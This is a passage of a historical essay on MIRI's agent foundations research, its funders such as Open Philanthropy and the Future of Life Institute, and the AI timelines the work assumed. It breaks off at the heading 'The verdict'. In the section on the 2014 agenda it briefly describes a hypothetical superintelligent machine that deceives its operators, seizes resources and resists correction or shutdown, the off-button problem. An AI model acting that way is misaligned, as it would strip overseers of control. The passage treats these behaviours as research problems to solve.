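# Philanthropic funding of MIRI's agent foundations research, 2015 to 2021, and the AI timelines it assumed

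## MIRI, its donors and what it means for research to need decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It received tens of millions of dollars between 2015 and 2021, much of it while pursuing agent foundations, a programme of mathematical research into how an ideal reasoning agent should think and decide. Its largest institutional funder, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, publicly expressed doubts about the programme but still increased its grants. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the total of those grants at more than $14.7 million by July 2022.

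When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, its technical advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led within 20 years to AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. That judgement, and the slow pace of this kind of theory, may suggest that MIRI and its donors assumed they had decades. Whether they did is hard to establish, because "counting on having decades" can mean several things, and each is a claim about different people.

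### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By 2003, according to MIRI, he had decided that he was wrong and that somebody would have to work out how to give such a system human values. He called this goal Friendly AI, and the problem was later called alignment.

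For most of the next decade, theory was only one of the institute's activities. Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts that gave rise to LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI, and the staff ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, they were also working on books about rationality, a fellowship and a plan for an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition. He reported that the institute spent roughly $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. He asked whether they could do much more with much more money. They had no immediate plans for it, though they thought a team ready to build Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year.

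The institute turned to technical research in 2013, the year it was renamed MIRI. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the Summit the previous December, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) added that the new name suited its shift towards technical work. It had also handed its training in rationality to another nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. At a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in MIRI (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, gave three reasons for the shift, none of which depended on when advanced AI would arrive. He thought that nobody else would make the technical progress, that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to build the systems, and that technical problems attracted stronger minds and more interest from academics.

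By 2015 MIRI was spending $1.65 million a year, slightly more than its $1.6 million income. It was still outside mainstream academia, and Open Philanthropy observed that its work did not always fall within an academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge it. Donors therefore had no readily available assessment of MIRI's research.

### The people and the funder

Yudkowsky remained a researcher at MIRI, and his views still carry great weight in its strategy. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer and the main author of the agent foundations agenda, became executive director in May 2015. *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015) announced the change and Muehlhauser's move to a research post at GiveWell. Malo Bourgon joined in 2012, after a master's degree in engineering, and, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, went on to run its operations. In 2023, MIRI made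 Bourgon chief executive, Soares president and Yudkowsky chair of the board, as it announced that year.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Holden Karnofsky was GiveWell's co-executive director during his early dealings with MIRI and Open Philanthropy's executive director when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. Nick Beckstead, its programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for risks from advanced AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

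Jaan Tallinn is the private donor whose name recurs. He was a founding engineer of Skype and co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to human survival. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* records that he was also an investor director of the AI company DeepMind.

### Some terms

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, even when the system is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Open Philanthropy preferred a broader term, transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI would very likely qualify. A system that lacked many other human abilities might also qualify if it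 could do everything human scientists do in developing some epoch-making technology, or if it greatly advanced surveillance or weapons. Transformative AI could therefore arrive well before AGI, so the two need separate forecasts.

A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to AGI or transformative AI arriving by various dates, so a single year doesn't fully describe them. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He also cited a 2014 survey that asked AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Someone who gave either answer could consistently have believed that such machines were probably decades away.

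Runway here means the time left for research before advanced AI arrives. Nonprofits also use the word for how long their reserves will last. MIRI held about $2.5 million in reserves when Open Philanthropy looked into it. General support is a grant that an organisation may spend as it sees fit, while a project grant pays for a named piece of work.

### An early argument about timing

Karnofsky and the institute's supporters were already arguing about timing in 2011. In May of that year he called Tallinn, by then a donor, and compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn granted that there was an "unknown gap" between the present and the time when anybody might need the work (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, an edited record of the call). But he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, which he said made him feel like somebody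 with a terminal disease. Even if it was too early to build safety tools, he thought doing nothing was much worse.

Karnofsky also thought there was a good chance that people would develop new tools for thinking about intelligence before anyone built AGI, and that those tools would make the institute's earlier work irrelevant. If he was right, early theory is wasted when AGI is far off. The advisers of 2016 worried about the opposite case, where AI comes soon. Both worries could be right, and the theory might then be useful only if there is enough time to finish it but not so much that better-equipped successors redo it.

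In 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. His summary of its outlook began with "some chance" of AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. That is a critic's paraphrase, and the range is wide enough to fit almost any research plan.

Karnofsky met with MIRI in October 2013, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Steinhardt and Amodei later served as technical advisers for the 2016 review. Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems behind Friendly AI would need solving, but he wanted to leave them until researchers had more advanced AI to experiment on. Trying to solve them by pure theory now struck him as "kind of weird". In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky replied that the work should start early because development might be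 faster and harder to control than anyone would like, and by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them.

Yudkowsky mentioned 30 years more than once at that meeting. He said he had little hope of approaching a careless AGI project "30 years from now" with results that would make it safe, and he expected that nobody would be working on one key problem even in 30 years. These remarks show the sort of timespan he had in mind, but they were not a forecast. When the discussion turned to question-answering AI, he allowed that a system with no goals of its own might be possible, but guessed that it would take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Amodei suggested that he was ruling it out because something else would happen first, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed. This exchange is more telling because it shows that he was already choosing between lines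 of research by asking whether there would be time for them. Presumably he thought there was a chance of enough time for his own.

### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that MIRI's work presupposed that AGI was decades away can mean one or more of three things. The researchers may have believed that AGI was decades away (*expectation*). The work may have been useful only if AGI was decades away, whatever anyone believed (*dependence*). Funders may have given because they expected that much time (*donors' reasons*).

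A researcher can choose work that needs decades without expecting AGI to be decades away, and a donor can fund that work without any view on timelines. In an invented case, Ruth is a mathematician who thinks it as likely as not that AGI will arrive within ten years, and sees one chance in five that it will take more than 25. She could work on a theory that would take 25 years to complete and would then cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. Or she could spend two years building a practical safeguard, which would almost certainly be ready in time but which she thinks would cut the chance by only one point. By her own figures, the theory would reduce the risk by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average and the safeguard by a little under 1, so she chooses the theory. Her donor has no opinion about when AGI will come and pays her because she trains good students.

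Ruth's work depends on decades that she does not expect to have, and her donor never thought about them. Dependence holds by itself.

Now suppose Ruth comes to believe AGI is 50 years off and, with the same donor, takes up the safeguard after all because it would protect people from lesser systems in the meantime. Then the claim about expectation holds and the other two fail. Suppose instead that she fears AGI in ten years again and still works on the safeguard, but has a new donor who is sure AGI is 50 years away and gives because a young field has time to grow. Then only the claim about donors' reasons holds.

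Actual cases are less tidy, partly because dependence comes in degrees. The advisers' 2016 judgement was weaker than the strict claim, since research that is "especially unlikely" to be useful still has some chance of being used. The judgement also covered only the case in which transformative AI came within 20 years and through deep learning, not AI that came as quickly by another route. It sounds like a statement about how long research takes, but it also set a date of 2036, 20 years after the review.

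A donor may expect transformative AI to take decades but give for other reasons. Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years is compatible with thinking it would probably take longer, but he offered the estimate as a reason for urgency. He wrote that without it, AI risk would probably still be a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but he would not rank the cause as highly as he planned to. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant to MIRI later in 2016, it cited doubt about its own assessment, the need for more researchers in the field and MIRI's early part in describing the alignment problem, along with several smaller considerations. It did not cite a long wait for transformative AI as a reason. General support makes it even harder to infer a donor's timelines from the research it funds, because the organisation can drop one line of research and take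 up another.

Each of the three claims therefore needs its own evidence for every decision from the 2014 agenda to MIRI's eventual change of course. The evidence for what MIRI's researchers expected should be forecasts they made at the time. In its own history, MIRI wrote that its leaders became more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive relatively soon. This suggests that they had been less concerned before, but MIRI wrote that account years afterwards. Whether the research needed decades depends on how long the theory would take and how its results were supposed to reach the systems that companies were building. The best evidence of donors' reasons is what they wrote when they gave, and where a donor left no explanation, the claim remains unsettled.

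## The 2014 research agenda and the money of 2015

MIRI published its research agenda on 23 December 2014 and introduced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both research fellows at MIRI, wrote the agenda, which came with six supporting papers. They had in mind a meeting in Puerto Rico that January, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was bringing together academic and industry AI researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. The list of research priorities that came out of the meeting drew heavily on MIRI's work, and soon afterwards Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Besides setting out a plan of work, the agenda introduced MIRI to a field whose journals had until recently rejected some of its papers because the motivation seemed odd. A revised version,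 Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), gave the programme its name.

### Three challenges

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* that a machine much smarter than people would by default have a reason to take the resources people are using, deceive its operators and resist repair, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. To avoid this, they wrote, people would have to work out how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps them correct it, since its first versions will contain mistakes.

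Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could settle any of this. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds better and better designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A far more capable system might surprise its makers in worse ways, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of why it would behave well. The account would state exactly what problem the system has to solve, then explain why this system solves it. The explanation could not be written until there was a working system, but researchers could start on the statement of the problem at once, and most of the agenda is about that.

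### Highly reliable agent design

The challenge of reliability had the most open questions. Soares and Fallenstein divided it into four topics, which together make up highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

*Realistic world-models.* An agent needs a model of its surroundings, but the best theory available in 2014 treated the agent as if it stood outside them. In a scheme that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, a predictor observes the world one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. It considers every computer program that could be producing the bits and favours short ones, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Marcus Hutter later extended the scheme to an agent, AIXI, that also acts. In both schemes the agent and the world only exchange signals, whereas a real machine is part of the world it models. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds such a machine should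 consider, and how it should weigh them. Specifying the machine's goals is also difficult. Suppose programmers want a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond by an arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a better physics in which atoms are no longer basic, it is unclear what it should count as diamond. Soares said in June 2015 that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued this goal.

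In decision theory, choosing the best action means comparing what would happen if the agent took each one, but a deterministic program will take only one, so the theory has to define what "would have happened" otherwise. The agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma between a program and its exact copy. Suppose each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets three years. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed, so confessing always saves a year, and both confess and get two years. But the copies must choose alike, so the only possible outcomes were one year each and two years each. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that takes such logical links into account, including the awkward case of an opponent who makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Bárász and colleagues had made some progress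 by writing programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove the other will, without becoming easy to exploit.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Ordinary probability theory deals only with ignorance of the facts themselves. For example, a ball dropped into a box containing a complicated machine may come out on the left or the right. Somebody who does not know which machine is in the box can give a probability to each side. Somebody with the full blueprint should, on the standard theory, be certain of the result, but working it out may take too long, so they still have to guess. A computer reasoning about what a piece of software will do is in the same position. The question is what starting probabilities it should give to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Hutter and colleagues had defined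 a set of probabilities with desirable properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program could approximate it. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, later came out of this topic.

*Vingean reflection.* An AI might become superintelligent by rewriting itself or designing a successor, and the outcome would then depend on how well it judged the new version. It could not work out what the successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would be no smarter. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Suppose a machine accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and the successor makes its own decisions by proof in the same logic. The natural argument for safety is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever this logic proves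 is true, but the machine cannot prove the second claim. By Löb's theorem, a logical system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove anything, including falsehoods. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle, and they had partial workarounds in toy models.

The other two challenges got one topic each. The topic for error tolerance was how to design an agent that reasons as if it may be flawed and so accepts correction, which MIRI called corrigibility. MIRI's toy version was a machine with an off button. The machine should shut down when somebody presses the button, but it should not press the button itself or stop anyone else from pressing it. If it prefers being off, it will want the button pressed, and if it prefers to keep running, it will try to prevent that.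 Stuart Armstrong had proposed making the machine indifferent between the two outcomes, which solved part of the problem.

The plan for value specification was to have a system learn what people want from examples, since nobody could write it all down. But a system trained on scenes of happy people marked as good and scenes of suffering people marked as bad might build simple animatronic figures that act happy. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that could notice such an ambiguity in its data and ask about it.

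### Why these problems, and why theory first

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics by four tests. A topic had to be *tractable*, with concrete open problems on which people could make progress immediately. It had to be *uncrowded*. They left out program verification, for example, though they thought it crucial, because many computer scientists were already working on it. It had to be *focused*, meaning that the results would help to align a system and not just make it more capable, though they conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty or of decisions might do both. Finally, it had to be work that people could not safely leave to machines. An AI with poor vision would have an incentive to improve it, and a capable enough AI could help with the engineering, but nobody could safely ask an AI with incentives to deceive its makers to remove those incentives.

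This last test shortened the list of things that had to come before AGI. Soares and Fallenstein thought people first needed only enough theory to build a reliable first system. Early smarter-than-human systems could then do much of the remaining alignment work, if people could trust their research.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to argue for doing theory first. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. Each step in arithmetic follows from the one before, he wrote, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed that a machine could in principle follow every line of play to its end, then work backwards to find the best move. No computer can follow every line, but a programmer who understands the method knows what a practical shortcut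 should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that in 2014 people understood general intelligence about as well as Poe had understood chess.

In a later summary of its 2015 posts, MIRI wrote that work on simplified models had laid foundations "decades before practical algorithms were available". In chess the wait was 47 years, counting from Shannon's work in 1950 to Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997. So early theory can keep its value through a long wait, which is a fair answer to somebody who thinks AGI is far off. The chess example is a much weaker argument that theory will be ready if the wait is short, because nobody in 1950 was about to build a strong chess program without Shannon's help.

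When Soares posted the agenda on LessWrong as *MIRI's technical research agenda*, commenters objected to the analogy. One argued that safety and capability have to develop together and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another said that engineers of bridges and aircraft had the basic laws but still needed experiments to deal with materials and air flow. Mark Friedenbach went further, arguing that the human mind, our one example of general intelligence, is a collection of learned rules of thumb, with no ideal procedure underneath for a theory to describe.

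Soares agreed with much of this. He agreed that a prototype would help, but nobody had one, and he thought it might be some time before anybody did. He also thought practical work would matter eventually, but he did not think existing systems were close enough to AGI for work on them to have much chance of being relevant later. He thought that deeper neural networks, among other things, would not be enough without further understanding.

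That is a belief about how far AI was from AGI, though it gives no date, and the choice of theory over experiment depended on it. If the neural networks of 2014 were early versions of AGI, then experiments on them were worth doing, and Friedenbach and the others had a strong case. Reviewers raised the same issue in 2016 when they asked how useful the theory would be if deep learning led to transformative AI.

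### "Decades away"

The agenda discusses timing in its introduction and closing section. In the introduction to the first version, Soares and Fallenstein asked only "Why now?" and gave no date. In the closing section, they admitted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant, a hazard of all work done in advance, but they thought it wiser to start than to assemble all the theory at the last minute. They thought waiting would reflect a fear of wasted effort more than a prudent calculation. They asked readers to imagine the chagrin if, "in a few decades", people urgently needed a mature theory of corrigibility and the field had made no further progress.

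The revised version omits the chagrin and expands the question in the introduction to ask why anyone should work on these problems now "if smarter-than-human AI is likely to be decades ..."

This can be taken as a premise. Soares and Fallenstein never disputed the "likely". In the closing section, "Why Start Now?", they placed superintelligent systems "firmly in the domain of futurism". In the abstract of the version published as a book chapter, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2017), they wrote that such systems "may be decades away". It seems natural to conclude that they planned for decades because they expected superintelligence to take that long.

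But the sentence states an objection, which the rest of the passage answers. This is clearer in the chapter's abstract, where the phrase follows "although" and leads up to the claim that an early start is prudent. An early start is easier to defend if AGI is close, so the authors gained nothing by assuming that it was far away. They were granting the point to readers who believed it, and they had met such readers. In June 2015 Soares listed the kinds of AI researcher who disagreed with MIRI, and one kind held that AI was hundreds of years off and nobody needed to worry yet.

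It would be a mistake to treat the question as a forecast. The authors may well have half agreed with the sceptic, and they claimed only that the work would help whether such systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years".

That line is a weaker defence than it looks. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that people will be better able to design safe systems in either case "if we understand these problems". The revised version has "if we understand solutions to these problems", which requires much more. A finished theory would be useful in ten years or in a hundred, but the sentence doesn't address whether anybody could finish one in ten. Elsewhere they wrote that the problems seemed open to progress in the near future, but that it was less clear whether anyone could fully solve them. So even if the results would be valuable whenever advanced AI arrived, the chance of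 having them in time depended on the date.

It was also unclear who would use the theory. In MIRI's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser granted that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasted this with what people would build if they had safety in mind from the beginning. Yudkowsky said that perhaps another 50 years of research would show how to get useful output from one kind of system, which breeds its own rules for modifying itself. More time before AGI would have helped the theory mature, but it would not have guaranteed that any project would be willing to build on it while others took the faster route.

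### What MIRI's leaders said about dates

Muehlhauser had written a blog essay about timelines in 2013, *When Will AI Be Created?* He concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. The following year an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discussed the essay along with Bostrom's pages on expert opinion. The surveys in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for 90%.

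Soares answered a question about his own timeline on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 June 2015, ten days after he took over from Muehlhauser. He gave a 90% interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", assuming no global catastrophe, and added that this meant he didn't know.

He did not give a median, and the interval is consistent with very different ones. If he spread his probability evenly over the years from 5 to 80, the median is a little over 42 years and the chance of AGI within 20 years is about 23%. If he thought in ratios, so that 5 to 20 years was as likely as 20 to 80, the median is 20 years and the chance is 50%. Either way, he gave substantial weight to AGI arriving within 20 years, the period in which the reviewers would soon judge MIRI's work especially unlikely to help.

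Another of his answers shows how much time he thought the theory could use. Asked whether MIRI's results might help others build dangerous AI, Soares accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring AGI sooner. He said he would still rather have ten years, and practical systems based on a decade of formal understanding, than 20 years and systems made of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". A researcher relying on a long wait for AGI would hardly offer to halve it. But the trade assumes that a decade is enough to develop the foundations, which he was careful not to promise. When another questioner asked about the next five years, he said his main hope was a theory of how to build a safe AI given unlimited computing power. He pointed out that he had been asked for his hopes, not his expectations, and declined to say how long any part would take.

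That summer's fundraising posts were no more definite about timelines. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares wrote that the institute's researchers "tend to lack strong beliefs" about when smarter-than-human AI would be developed. They thought human-equivalent AI was likely within a century and superintelligence was possible in the next few decades.

In August, MIRI used this uncertainty to argue for starting safety work early, in a post called *When AI Accelerates AI*. Progress in AI may speed up because AI can help with AI research, because investment grows as systems improve, or because one insight unlocks several others. If it does, advanced AI might keep looking just as far off until shortly before it arrives, and anybody who waited for it to look near would start too late. MIRI also acknowledged that some of the reasons to expect a speed-up are equally reasons to expect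 AI later than many researchers thought. The argument therefore doesn't depend on short timelines, but it does assume that people can usefully start safety work early, which the LessWrong critics disputed.

All this is evidence against at least the strict form of the claim that MIRI's leaders expected advanced AI to be decades away. Between 2013 and 2015 they did not say they expected this, and Soares gave a range that began at five years. They did, however, act as if it was quite possible that advanced AI would take decades.

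### The Future of Life Institute grant

FLI asked for research proposals early in 2015 and planned to give out about $6 million of Musk's money. Nearly 300 applicants replied, and 37 projects won funding. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, MIRI won $299,310. Of this, $250,000 was to pay for workshops and a few person-years of work on the agenda's open problems over three years. The other $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that used empirical data to study the implications of advanced AI. MIRI's researchers also joined two projects led by others, one on learning human preferences from imperfect behaviour and one on self-reference in a theorem prover.

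The grant of $250,000 over three years was small for MIRI, averaging about $83,000 a year, or 5% of what the institute spent in 2015. Its source mattered more, because this was the first time a grant competition aimed at mainstream academics had funded the agenda.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the pool, about a sixth of the new total. Its staff had followed the competition closely, with help from Amodei, by then one of its technical advisers, and decided that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives reasons that have little to do with the date of AGI. The staff found it plausible that AI would match people at a wide range of tasks "sometime this century". They wanted the first formal competition in the field to go well so that it would not discourage talented applicants. They also valued breadth, because they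 thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter.

Supporting a broad range of approaches is a good reason to fund MIRI without being convinced by its work. With low confidence, Open Philanthropy named several research directions as particularly promising. These included making AI systems' reasoning transparent, keeping them reliable in unfamiliar settings and getting them to judge their own uncertainty, but not agent foundations. It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy's money reached MIRI, since Open Philanthropy's page does not identify the projects that would have gone unfunded without it. The page disclosed several personal connections. Muehlhauser now worked for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

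### The summer fundraiser

MIRI opened its own fundraiser on 17 July. It set five funding goals instead of one and described what it would do with the money at each level (MIRI, 2015).

| Target | What MIRI told donors it would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Keep twelve months of reserves and add one to three researchers to a team of five |
| $500,000 | Grow to about ten core researchers, perhaps with one or two specialists in type theory |
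| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world and make better job offers |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, hold specialised conferences and build up reserves |
| $6 million | Start further research teams with very different approaches to alignment |

The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had raised in one drive (Soares, 2015). That was equal to nearly two-fifths of the institute's income for the year. The average gift was about $2,400, but most donors probably gave much less, because the large donors who usually matched others' gifts gave directly this time. MIRI passed its first two targets and adopted a plan for faster growth.

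The donors paid for a bigger team and a year of reserves, without committing themselves to 20 years of theory. Even the agenda was open to change, since reaching the $6 million target would have paid for people to try something else. MIRI adopted a second agenda, on machine learning, the next year.

Soares (2015), in *MIRI Fundraiser*, urged donors to give soon, writing that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years. A donor who preferred to wait would have to earn almost 15% a year to match that. Soares expected big funders to arrive within five years, after which money would be easier to find, and he thought that research groups that grew early could shape what the newcomers worked on. He also thought MIRI might miss its best opportunities if it began to expand in 2018 instead of 2015. These reasons were about the field, not AGI, and someone who expected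 AGI in 15 years could accept them as well as someone who expected it in 50.

Few of the 263 donors recorded why they gave. One commenter under that post had donated $50 the year before and $100 the previous week, but was unsure about making a larger gift because they lacked the training to judge MIRI's research. Waiting until mainstream AI researchers took MIRI seriously would settle the doubt, but by then the money would do less good.

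## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review and its $500,000 grant

Donors without the training to judge MIRI's research had little to go on until September 2016, when Open Philanthropy published an assessment of it. The twelve reviewers it recruited were mostly unimpressed, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It explained the decision at some length because it expected other donors to want a frank account. The advisers' judgement about deep learning and the next 20 years came from this review, and how much weight that judgement deserves depends on who made it and what they had read.

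### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff so that it could judge what the next recruit might add. It also wanted to avoid older papers on which MIRI might have worked with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

MIRI sent a conference paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a computer logic that reasons about its own proofs, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and two new papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. It presented a fifth result, logical induction, in person because nobody had written it up. All but the Fallenstein and Kumar paper were about logical uncertainty. All five results belonged to highly reliable agent design,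 so the reviewers' samples included none of MIRI's work on corrigibility or on learning what people value.

Open Philanthropy sent each of the four written papers to two of its four advisers, who were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Most papers had two outside reviewers, but the Fallenstein and Kumar paper had only one because few people had the background to assess it. Logical induction had none because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey and Christiano heard the presentation of it and wrote reviews.

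The outside reviewers and the advisers had different jobs, which Nick Beckstead explained in an email reprinted in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outside reviewers were to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and how difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much further work of this kind would reduce the risks from AI. Dewey spent his 100 hours on the agenda itself, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, he, Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

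So the judgment on whether MIRI's research would make AI safer came from four advisers and three staff members, not from the outside experts. Karnofsky had written in May that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends of his, fairly early in their careers, and not a representative sample of AI researchers. All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and MIRI (2016) noted that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund related work. The advisers knew the subject better than almost anyone else Open Philanthropy could have asked, but they also had their own research priorities.

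### What the reviewers made of the papers

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. They cover the three papers MIRI had already finished and released.

The best-received paper, by Fallenstein and Kumar, deals with the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a machine has in proving that a successor using the same logic is safe. They worked in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language for checking proofs by computer. To get around the obstacle, they assumed a stack of extremely large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, whose existence cannot be proved from the ordinary axioms of mathematics. Each approval uses up one cardinal, so with three, a program can approve a new version, which can approve another, which can approve one more. They wrote software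 that produces the necessary proofs for a stack of any height.

The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program. Such a program would need a working proof checker inside the logic, and as far as the reviewer could tell, they had not built one.

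The advisers were less hopeful. One thought the paper took a real step towards solving a neat model problem, in which an operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. This adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research, including the proposals to the Future of Life Institute. They thought it relied on somewhat less plausible assumptions about how people would build AI, but that the case for its relevance was much stronger if those assumptions held. The other adviser considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual. They expected future AI agents to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. If people did build agents that ran on proofs, the adviser wrote, the world was "probably on a much longer timeline" and the problem was less urgent.

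In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a program to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. For example, it should give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that a digit of pi too far out for any computer to reach is a 7, and its probabilities for the ten possible digits should add up to 1. No program can obey the rules of probability for every statement in arithmetic, so Garrabrant and colleagues defined a weaker standard. Their program revises its guesses as it gets more time, settles towards a final probability for each statement, and respects certain logical links between statements.

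One outside reviewer doubted that this would help anybody who has to make a decision soon. The program's running time grows doubly exponentially. If it grew as 2^(2^n), the fifth stage would take about four billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also strongly suspected that no method could tell how far an early guess was from the final one. After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area. The other outside reviewer wanted to see a natural example in which the program gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

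The adviser whose review of this paper was published found it better written than the average conference paper but doubted that it had much to do with safety. A program can miss patterns and still be safe if it knows how unsure it is. It can also meet the paper's standard while being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time, and in the real world it may have to act before then. The adviser preferred work such as a recent fix to Q-learning, a popular trial-and-error method for training AI systems that tends to overestimate how good a situation is.

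The other Garrabrant paper is about learning from delayed results. A program predicts the outcomes of longer and longer computations by drawing on a set of forecasters, and it gets the results that show which forecasters were right only after a delay. Long delays can make learning impossible. If the result of the *n*th prediction takes about *eⁿ* steps to arrive, then after a million predictions the program has received about 14 results. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assumed that one forecaster was already as accurate as the available information allows, and described a program whose performance would eventually match that forecaster's.

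This paper got the worst reviews. One outsider found gaps in the central proof and suspected that someone could repair them with considerable effort. This reviewer also thought it nearly self-defeating to allow unlimited computing power when the original question was how to reason without enough of it, and estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other outsider thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The adviser thought there wasn't much left to solve once you assume that a forecaster who is good at quick computations is also good at slow ones. But the adviser also thought that AI systems with a better theoretical basis were likely to be safer, and that it was worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's general approach.

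Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

### The verdict

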